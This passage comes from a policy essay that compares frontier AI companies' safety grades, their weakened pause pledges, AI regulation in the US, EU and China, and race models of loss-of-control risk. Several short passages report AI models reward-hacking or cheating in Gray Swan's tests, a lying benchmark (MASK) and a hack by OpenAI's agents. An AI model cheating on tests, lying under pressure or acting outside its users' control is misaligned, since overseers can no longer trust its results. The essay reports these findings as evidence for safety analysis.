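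Even this is generous, because it treats *q* as fixed. Companies are most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close behind, so *q* is probably lowest in a tight race, which is when people most want a careful company to win.

### Changes in rank

The last two editions of the safety index, whose evidence ends on 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026, show how companies' safety scores and rankings changed over less than seven months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the top three places, and none of their scores changed by more than 0.07. Below them, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

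The ranks exaggerate some of this movement. In winter only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth, so a small change could reorder those companies. xAI fell by much more than that, 0.52 points, but DeepSeek fell by 0.55 and lost only one place. Two reviewers also left the institute's panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators for major incidents and military use to the domain on current harms.

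The table gives each American company's letter grade in winter and then in summer.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B → C+ | B → C+ | C+ → C+ | D → D+ | D → D- |
| Current harms | C+ → B- | C- → C | C → C | D+ → D- | F → F |
| Safety frameworks | C+ → B- | C+ → C+ | C+ → C | D+ → C- | D+ → D |
| Existential safety | D → D+ | D → D+ | D → D | F → F | F → F |
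| Governance and accountability | B- → B | C+ → C | C- → C- | D → D+ | D → F |
| Information sharing | A- → B+ | B → B- | C → B- | D- → D+ | C → D |

Reviewers criticised xAI for publishing no data on whether its models could speed up AI research and for making weak attempts to draw out its models' dangerous abilities. They wrote that its Grok 4 model was regressing and had "concerning propensities". They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company has no procedure linking test results to releases.

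xAI's grade for safety frameworks fell from D+ to D between the two editions, although its risk management framework hadn't changed. The framework dates from August 2025, before either edition's cut-off, so the reviewers had either become stricter or compared it with rivals' newer documents.

Most of xAI's decline came in governance and information sharing, the two domains where the institute's survey probably matters most. Sixteen of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing policies, which count towards governance, and responding to the survey earns credit for information sharing. xAI responded in winter but not in summer, and Meta did the reverse, so some of the swap between them reflects which company responded. A company that stops answering questions about safety has still changed its conduct, but that is weaker evidence of danger than dropping a safeguard would be.

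The reasons the Future of Life Institute gives for xAI's lower grades concern tests, rules and harms. Any link to the company's move into SpaceX or the loss of Musk's co-founders is a guess.

The link between people and practices is better documented at Meta. The company published a new safety framework in April 2026 that covers loss of control, and it ran more internal and external tests than before. Reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership. They also found that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops a former employee from criticising the company. Improvements that followed one change of leadership could be lost after another, especially if former staff can't speak publicly about it.

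### The pledges to pause

The top three companies' scores have stayed steady, but their promises have changed. In 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

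Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own. They wrote that OpenAI's framework "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". Such a provision, called a competitor clause, lets a developer relax a safeguard if rivals go ahead without it. OpenAI could therefore loosen its rules even if its own models were as dangerous as before.

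OpenAI's current framework is from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision, so Anthropic was following at least one rival when it made its own promises conditional. The dates therefore don't fully support one reviewer's claim that Anthropic's retreat undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

The index barely reflects this loss. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- over the same period, because reviewers still found its document the most detailed, with the clearest thresholds and the most outside review. Meta's grade also rose, OpenAI's stayed the same and only Google DeepMind's fell. A framework can describe risk more thoroughly while committing the company to less, and a buyer or official who looked only at the grade would miss that.

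### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's current competitor clauses are in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy's two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

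- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as long as necessary, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
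- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay covers a close race with at least one careless rival, because one requires Anthropic to have a significant lead and the other requires all its competitors to have strong safeguards. In this situation, which worried people describe most often, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". It also concedes that it often won't know which scenario it is in and will have to rely on its best judgment.

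The clauses apply equally to American and Chinese competitors. One careless company near the frontier, whether xAI or a Chinese developer, would release Anthropic from both commitments to delay. Anthropic's caution therefore depends partly on the conduct of the companies it is supposed to be safer than. This resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be only as safe as its advantage allows.

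Anthropic has also changed its definition of a highly capable model. In July, it specified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define. That is reasonable, but it means AI could be doing much of the work at Anthropic before either commitment to delay applied.

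Anthropic has revised its safety policy often, issuing four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and another five between February and July 2026. Some made the rules stricter. In April 2026, for example, the Long Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

Other revisions made the rules easier to meet. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It first activated that set of safeguards the same month. Anthropic argued that this protection was unnecessary because the relevant threats mostly involved large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, rather than an employee stealing the model. The timing still fits the complaint by Yudkowsky and Soares that Anthropic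 changes its commitments at the last minute. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so the company can withdraw its own commitments.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February revision. The first was that its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

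The second reason was politics. Anthropic had hoped that governments and rivals would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, but Washington came to care more about competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, concludes that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

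These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

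*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, adds that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. On this view, people who thought Anthropic had bound itself had misread the policy. A commenter in the post's LessWrong discussion was less sure, because an earlier description of such commitments had said that developers would delay "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd if that had meant delaying only when everyone else did too.

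Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for the competitive pressure they now cite. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that they spent years stalling regulation and could have avoided the race by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said, and he finds Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. The charge of stalling regulation fits Anthropic less well than its rivals, since the institute's reviewers credit it with generally positive engagement on policy and describe OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile to safety rules.

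The criticism became more organised in November 2026. The day before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which accuses the company of watering down its commitments while racing towards superintelligence. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the centre's account of the campaign it led. The account says criticism came late because Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are roughly its only funders, which discourages researchers from speaking against the company. If that is even partly true, Anthropic's good reputation among safety researchers is weaker evidence than it seems.

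Anthropic is right that a lone pause does little if several equally capable rivals carry on. But its old pledge was still useful because it let outsiders predict what the company would do. Under the new policy, outsiders can't tell in advance whether a dangerous test result would lead to a delay, because that depends on Anthropic's private judgment of its rivals.

The leading companies have also made similar statements about a joint pause. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, within days of each other. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such call depends on several companies in several countries stopping at once, under terms they can all verify. No company has committed to going first, and nobody has defined what would trigger a pause or end it.

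### Companies that look for problems

Comparing companies by their failures is biased against those that test their models, record what goes wrong and publish the results, because they give critics more material than companies that do none of these things.

OpenAI, for example, was the only company to disclose how outside testing relates to its own staff's use of its models, and it admitted that the testing was finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before using a model widely inside the company. Its rivals may do the same or worse, but they received no such specific recommendation because they hadn't disclosed their practices. Similarly, Anthropic's account of its ambiguous biology results shows a weakness in its methods that a company without a laboratory trial would never discover.

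A developer can also have a clean record because nobody has looked into it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers, and the institute's reviewers disagreed about how to judge this. Some noted the absence of incidents, while others thought there was too little to evaluate. Google DeepMind faced complaints of retaliation and open dissent from employees over military contracts. These count against it, but they also show that its employees can voice objections.

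Disclosure doesn't always lower a company's standing. Reviewers praised Alibaba for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Tegmark also took comfort from the fact that more than half the companies answered the latest survey, after few had shown interest at first. If reviewers reward openness, companies have some reason to keep it up. But the reward is small compared with the damage from admitting a serious failure, particularly for a company that has shareholders and faces lawsuits.

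Some of those lawsuits already treat the companies as equally dangerous. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to stop what they call an "unlawful path to disaster". The plaintiffs argue that none of the five understands its systems or knows how to control them, and they cite the companies' own leaders on the severity of the threat as evidence.

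### Erosion or lasting differences

The evidence supports two readings. The first is that competition is wearing away the differences between developers, and that a company that is careful today will become careless under enough pressure. All four companies that reviewers named had weakened their pledges to pause. Some costly safety practices have also disappeared. In winter, the Future of Life Institute marked Anthropic down for leaving out a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. By summer, no company in the institute's index had run one on its flagship model.

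The other reading is that companies respond differently to the same pressure, and that those differences last. The gap between the highest and lowest American scores grew by more than a quarter between the two editions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies are becoming alike. Anthropic has also kept at least one rule that cost it business. Around the time it revised its pledge, it refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

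Cheating rates also differed among newer models in Gray Swan's tests, published six months after the index's cut-off. According to iAfrica, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, a small fraction of the rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The index ranked Google DeepMind third, so its rankings would not have predicted all of these results. OpenAI and Anthropic did well in both, which suggests that their lead over xAI extends beyond documentation.

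Each reading seems right about a different kind of practice. Companies still differ in how much they test, what they publish and how well their models behave, and these differences have lasted for at least a year among the leaders. Their promises to stop have become much more alike, and all of these promises now depend to some extent on what rivals do. Testing and publishing bring a leading company some expense and embarrassment, while stopping could make it lose the lead.

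Whether a developer's safety record lasts matters most to people who fear loss of control, since a company that found a misaligned model it couldn't fix would have to hold it back. Current evidence gives fairly good reason to expect that Anthropic or OpenAI would be more likely than xAI to notice such a problem, but much less reason to expect that either would stop if a careless rival were a few months behind.

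## Whether governments narrow or override the differences

Anthropic's commitments to delay development no longer apply when a careless rival is close behind, but a government can give orders to the rival too. If a country's laws make its worst developer more careful, or its government takes over development shortly before superintelligence, then a developer's country matters even if companies make most safety decisions today.

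The safety index gives a rough idea of how much a legal minimum could change the comparison. Suppose American law raised xAI's score from 0.65 to Meta's 1.32 and changed nothing else. The range among the five American companies would fall from 2.01 points to 1.34, and the gap between the American and Chinese averages would grow from 1.04 to 1.18. The share of the variance within countries would drop from 57% to about 37%. If each government instead took over its companies and merged them into one project, comparing developers would be the same as comparing countries.

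### What the rules require

| Rules | Duties that bear on catastrophic risk | Developers covered | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Same | January 2027 |
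| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to New York's, plus whistleblower protections and a yearly independent audit | Same | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises on internal controls and outside auditors | Six companies that signed | September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, keep a safety framework, report incidents | More models than the American laws cover, including some smaller ones | Enforceable since August 2026 |
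| China's rules on AI services | Security assessments and content labels, with no explicit duties on frontier risks | Services offered to the public | From 2023 |

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime such as a cyberattack without supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) attacks Anthropic for favouring a similar threshold, which he reads as permission for a model to kill up to 50 people at a time. That is unfair, since ordinary law still applies to smaller harms,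 but developers' special duties do begin only at the threshold.

California's law lets developers decide how to manage these risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. This lets officials who don't yet know which precautions work collect evidence before they write stricter rules. Its weakness as a legal minimum is that a careless company can publish a poor framework.

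The bills that became law are also the milder ones. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that required yearly outside audits and set fines of up to 30% of a model's computing cost for repeat violations. Its successor caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York dropped compulsory outside testing from its bill before the governor signed it, and among the three states only Illinois now requires audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, observes that these laws mirror what the industry already does. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* agrees but sees a benefit, because writing common practice into law holds competitors to the same standard. That ought to affect xAI more than Anthropic, which endorsed the California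 law.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover a serious hack by OpenAI's agents, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, thinks settling for the narrower one was a mistake.

The most important AI developers in the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, have signed the White House accord, as has Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls it "tantamount today to no regulation". Signing may still make it more embarrassing for xAI to refuse an auditor. No results are available to show whether the accord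 has changed any signatory's conduct.

The federal government also opposes the state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would replace them. The legal minimum for American developers could therefore become weaker before the Illinois audits begin in 2028, the year by which Anthropic expects very powerful AI.

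### Whether xAI and Meta have moved

If the laws are improving the worst American developers, the effect should appear first in their safety frameworks, which the laws regulate directly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, companies weakened or removed 75%. They also added 173 new commitments, so weakenings and removals make up just under half of all changes.

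The table shows Zhu's counts for five American companies that published revised frameworks after California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The column for weaker commitments includes those that a company removed or moved out of the framework's binding text.

| Company | Revision | Weaker | Stronger | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
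| Meta | Version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | First version to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Meta is the best example of a weaker developer moving towards the careful ones. The California law may have sped up Meta's revision of its safety rules, but it doesn't fully explain the change. The index reviewers linked Meta's new attitude to a change of leadership, and Meta, like xAI, had begun writing a structured framework before the law took effect. Many companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such rules, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

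xAI's case is less encouraging. It issued a framework dated 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, that declares its own compliance with the law. Zhu counts nine material changes from the previous version, eight of them additions or improvements. The safety index's lower grade for xAI's framework rested on the August 2025 document, so it may not reflect these changes. Six months later xAI revised the framework again, and this time it weakened or dropped more than twice as many commitments as it strengthened.

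The December framework also shows how little a developer can promise while claiming to comply. xAI (2025) requires a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, before release. If Grok 4.3's MASK score of 48.3 measures the same thing as the threshold, the model passed by less than two points. If keeping a system running in an emergency would make a catastrophe materially more likely, xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

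California requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. Zhu found no published account of any xAI revision, including the one from June. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, which leaves "material modification" undefined, but a state attorney general would have to pursue omissions like this for the duty to have any force. At the companies that did publish accounts of their revisions, readers could not identify 67% of the material changes from those accounts after the law took effect, compared with 60% before. There are too few revisions to conclude that the law made disclosure worse, but they show no sign that it made companies more open.

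Zhu's counts warrant some caution because Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and checked it, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The coding did not obviously favour Anthropic, whose revision was among the most heavily weakened. Some of that weakening may also be less serious than it looks, because Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments to a separate legal compliance document.

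The differences between American companies might therefore shrink because careful developers loosen their promises faster than careless ones improve. The differences in how their models behave show little sign of shrinking so far. Nearly a year after California's law took effect, Gray Swan's tests still found a gap of about 50 percentage points in reward hacking between OpenAI's best model and xAI's Grok 4.7. The state laws don't limit how often models may cheat, so xAI could comply with all of them without narrowing that gap.

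### Mistral and the European rules

Mistral seems to be strong evidence against the idea that regulation makes companies careful. It is based in the region with the strictest rules for general-purpose AI, yet it came last in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. The institute found no full safety framework or published governance structure at Mistral, and reports that the company's leaders play down or dismiss frontier risk.

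The timing weakens the example, because regulators could enforce the European duties on developers like Mistral only from August 2026, two months after the index stopped collecting evidence. The index also measures much more than legal compliance. For example, it gives credit for supporting outside safety researchers and endorsing a public statement on superintelligence, so a company could meet every European duty and still get a poor grade.

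Another problem with treating Mistral as the test is that the European rules apply to every company that sells in Europe, including Anthropic and xAI. If the rules work, they should improve safety at every developer that wants European customers, so European developers need not end up safer than American ones. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers.

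Still, Mistral had two years between the passage of the AI Act in 2024 and the start of enforcement. American companies used some of that time to write documents, while Mistral published no full framework. It might have thought its models were too far behind the frontier to be dangerous, or that European officials would be lenient with a local company. Its record to June suggests that a law doesn't change a reluctant company before someone enforces it. The next edition of the index will be a fairer test, especially if Mistral still has no framework several months into enforcement.

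### What the Chinese rules can explain

China's main binding rules on chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, took effect in August 2023. Companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government before offering the public a service that could sway opinion. The rules don't apply to systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public. The rules therefore give Beijing much control over what released chatbots tell people, but little over a dangerous system still in the laboratory, where humans might first lose control of it.

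China's rules nevertheless seem to shape what its companies do about safety. The Future of Life Institute thinks regulation largely explains the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If so, it could also be why their scores are much closer together than those of American companies. Nationality would then explain more about the safety practices of Chinese developers than of American ones, which have mostly written their own rules.

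Missing evidence could also explain the similar scores. The companies' models differ more than their documents do. On MASK, for example, Alibaba's model did much worse than Z.ai's. So Chinese developers probably make some consequential choices of their own.

If these companies do mostly wait for the government's instructions, which the institute calls "complete passivity", Beijing could change their practices quickly. A rule requiring tests for loss of control before any large model is used, inside or outside the company, might improve safety practices at all three at once. The American state laws would do little to improve them. DeepSeek's R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a twenty-fifth of the amount at which those laws apply to a developer, though newer Chinese models may be larger.

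### Whether Washington would take over

A government that thought superintelligence was close might go beyond regulating developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the American government would be running some form of superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that a weapon of this importance would need a military chain of command. He thought the companies might become something like defence contractors, still private but working to the government's orders.

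This kind of direction is more likely than outright ownership because it gives the government most of what it wants without the cost and legal trouble of buying or seizing a company. There are already signs of it. After Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared, the White House briefly considered compulsory review of the most capable models, then settled for a voluntary scheme in June 2026. The government has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and in 2026 it had individual companies restrict particular models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

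Some people want the government to take over AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for seizing them without rescuing their owners, because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He also objects to the industry embedding itself in the security state. Nationalisation could make that worse, unless a civilian agency ran the companies and kept the security services at a distance.

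The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central management or state ownership. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that a takeover is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about a technology that officials come to see as decisive in war. The American government controlled the first nuclear weapons, and the question is whether it would see superintelligence as more like them or more like the internet.

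The present government has resisted regulation and wants American companies to sell AI widely, so it is unlikely to take over AI developers early. But it could still want control of AI that gives a military advantage. Its response to Mythos suggests that it would act when a model's capabilities alarmed it, rather than on a schedule set by law.

### Whether Beijing would act sooner

Beijing would find it easier than Washington to take control of AI developers. Chinese companies have weaker courts and a more restricted press to appeal to, and they already accept political direction on what their models can discuss. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, whatever the motive, suggests that it will interfere with developers' most important supplies. A national project might also appeal to Beijing because it could pool scarce chips among several companies.

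Beijing may not act sooner than Washington, even though it could. China's main AI plan doesn't mention superintelligence, and officials who see AI mostly as a way to improve factories and public services have little reason to seize a laboratory. They may also be slow to hear that a system has become dangerous. The argument that Beijing would act first is therefore fairly convincing if both governments recognise the danger at the same time, but much weaker if Washington recognises it first, which is likely because it has closer contact with the leading developers.

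### What a takeover would do to a careful company

A government takeover could remove some of the pressure that makes companies careless. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel, giving it a strong financial reason not to pause. A government could bear that cost, provide security against foreign spies that companies can't manage alone, and stop American developers from racing one another.

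The race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that ending a race between companies may reduce the risk only slightly if the governments that replace them mind losing to each other twice as much. If no team knows anyone's capability and *μ* is 1, as in the earlier example, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60% chance of disaster, while two national projects with an enmity of 1 would still have a 50% chance.

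The effect on safety practices would depend on which company's people and habits the project kept. The five American companies average 1.78 on the safety index, so a project that matched their average would be a large improvement on xAI but worse than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A government could build the project around the most careful company, but it would probably choose the most capable one or the one most willing to cooperate.

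Safety culture could suffer even if the government chose well. Anthropic was a separate company with other customers, so it could refuse to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons. Staff on a state project could be ordered to do that work, and those who objected most might leave. Secrecy would make it harder for those who stayed to publish results, bring in outside testers or warn the public. That would weaken one of the main arguments for preferring an American developer, which is that the world would hear about its mistakes. State law might not help, since all three states exclude lawful activity by the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

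### Signs that it is happening

The clearest early sign in the United States would be a change from voluntary to compulsory testing, with officials able to block a model's release or internal use. Stronger evidence would include staff needing security clearances, research teams ceasing to publish, the government taking shares or board seats, or an order for rivals to pool computing power. Contracts to sell models to the armed forces are weak evidence, because companies can sign them and still control how they train their models.

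In China, outsiders would have to rely more on indirect signs of a government takeover, such as senior researchers disappearing from public conferences, several companies sharing one pool of chips, or DeepSeek and Z.ai no longer releasing their weights. Both companies still let anyone download their models, which is fairly good evidence that Beijing does not yet treat the models as strategic weapons. If they stopped, it would not prove a takeover, since Alibaba's decision to keep its best model private may be purely commercial. A sudden change by several companies at once would be harder to explain by commercial motives.

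## The argument for an American lead when developers differ

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has taken over its country's AI companies, so for now an American lead means that one American company is ahead. Whether that lowers the risk of losing control of AI depends on how dangerous each American company is and how likely each one is to lead.

### A risk for each developer

Suppose one developer builds superintelligence before anyone else. Let *w* be a developer's chance of being first, and *d* the chance that it then loses control of the system. The total risk is the sum of *w* × *d* over all developers. The risk if America leads is the same sum over American developers only, with *w* replaced by each one's chance of being first given that an American developer is first. The risk if China leads is calculated the same way for Chinese developers.

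The figures in this example are invented. A careful American developer has a 10% chance of losing control, a middling one 20% and a careless one 40%. The average for Chinese developers is 30%. The table compares two sets of probabilities for which American company leads.

| Chances of leading (careful, middling, careless) | Risk if America leads | Moving ten points of probability from China to America | Moving ten points from the careless American to the careful one |
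|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 20% | Saves 1 point | Saves 3 points |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 31% | Adds 0.1 points | Saves 3 points |

In the first row, the American risk is 4 + 8 + 8 = 20%, ten points below China's, so raising America's chance of being first from 70% to 80%, for example, lowers the overall risk by one point. In the second row, the American risk is 1 + 6 + 24 = 31%, slightly above China's, so the same change raises the overall risk slightly. In both rows, the risks of the two American companies differ by 30 points, so moving ten points of the chance of being first from the riskier company to the safer one lowers the overall risk by three points.

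The three American companies' simple average risk is 23% in both rows, which is lower than China's. The lower average doesn't help in the second row, because the careless company is the most likely to lead.

The table also assumes that a policy raises every American company's chances in proportion. If the careful company gained all ten points, the total risk would fall by 2 points, but if the careless one gained them all, it would rise by 1 point, even in the first row.

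At the end of 2026, the real chances are probably closer to those in the first row. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. They also have the best scores on the AI Safety Index. If each had a 50% chance of being the American leader, the leader's expected score would be 2.47, compared with 1.78 for the average American company in the index. The gap between the countries would grow from 1.04 points to 1.73, while the two companies' scores are only 0.38 points apart.

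On those assumptions, the leader's country matters more than which American company leads. But index scores can't be converted into risks. The Chinese leader might also be Moonshot, which the index doesn't grade, and one very strong model from xAI would change the American companies' chances of leading.

Another weakness of the formula is that it allows only one winner. Anthropic's policy paper on China rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. If several developers build superintelligence in turn, their risks accumulate. Suppose all three American companies in the example built it and their outcomes were independent. The chance that at least one lost control would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 57%, whichever company went first.

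Being first would then reduce the risk only if the careful company could make the others safer or protect people from their systems. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it could do both. He expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a leader's good practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

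This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and laxer practices can spread too, as the weakened pledges to pause suggest. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes up the second concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", and that setting an example is therefore a poor reason to race towards superintelligence when a company could set one from second place.

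### The usable lead

The risk *d* isn't fixed either. A developer with time to spare can test more, delay a release or fix a fault. That spare time is its usable lead, which depends on its nearest rival of any nationality.

If a careful American developer is six weeks ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of its nearest Chinese one, it can spend six weeks on safety without losing first place. The next table shows what happens if the lead over China doubles.

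| | China six months behind | China a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| American rivals keep going | Six weeks | Six weeks |
| American rivals agree to wait | Six months | One year |

A longer American lead over China gives a careful developer extra time only if American companies have agreed to wait. Under such an agreement, the developer could use every additional month of the lead. Anyone who wants a longer lead for the sake of safety therefore needs a way to make American companies wait, and supporters of waiting have a reason to care about the gap with China.

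The agreement would have to include every American company near the front. If the three leaders signed but an American company four months behind them did not, they could use only four months of their six-month lead over China.

Slowing down instead of stopping would spread the usable time over a longer period without adding to it. If all the American companies have a nine-month lead over China and drop to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, China catches up after 18 months. By then the American companies have made nine months' worth of progress, so they have delayed their systems by nine months, the same as if they had stopped completely until China caught up. In general, if the lead is *g* and the Americans go at a fraction *f* of their old speed, China catches up after *g*/(1 − *f*) and the delay is still *g*. The delay could be longer in practice, because Chinese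 companies that train on the answers of American models would have less to copy.

Losing first place also does not always reduce safety. If the company that takes the lead is just as careful, the risk of losing control of AI barely changes, although the overtaken company loses money. Someone worried about extinction would presumably be less concerned if OpenAI took the lead than if xAI did. A company that waits until a careful rival passes it has used more than its usable lead, but it may have done little harm.

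### The two gaps at the end of 2026

Amodei puts the usual gap between American developers at a few months at most, and their usual lead over China at no more than six months to a year, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He was explaining why a six-week delay was "substantial", so he had some reason to make the gaps sound small. But his figures are close to other estimates, such as that of Scher and colleagues, who thought a Chinese company could catch up about six months after an American pause.

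If the figures are right, competition among American companies currently limits how long a leader can wait. An agreement among them might extend the usable lead from a few months at most to between six months and a year.

Released models are an imperfect guide to these gaps because companies sometimes hold back their best ones. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But delaying a release mainly reduces harmful use by customers, since the developer can still use the model to build the next one.

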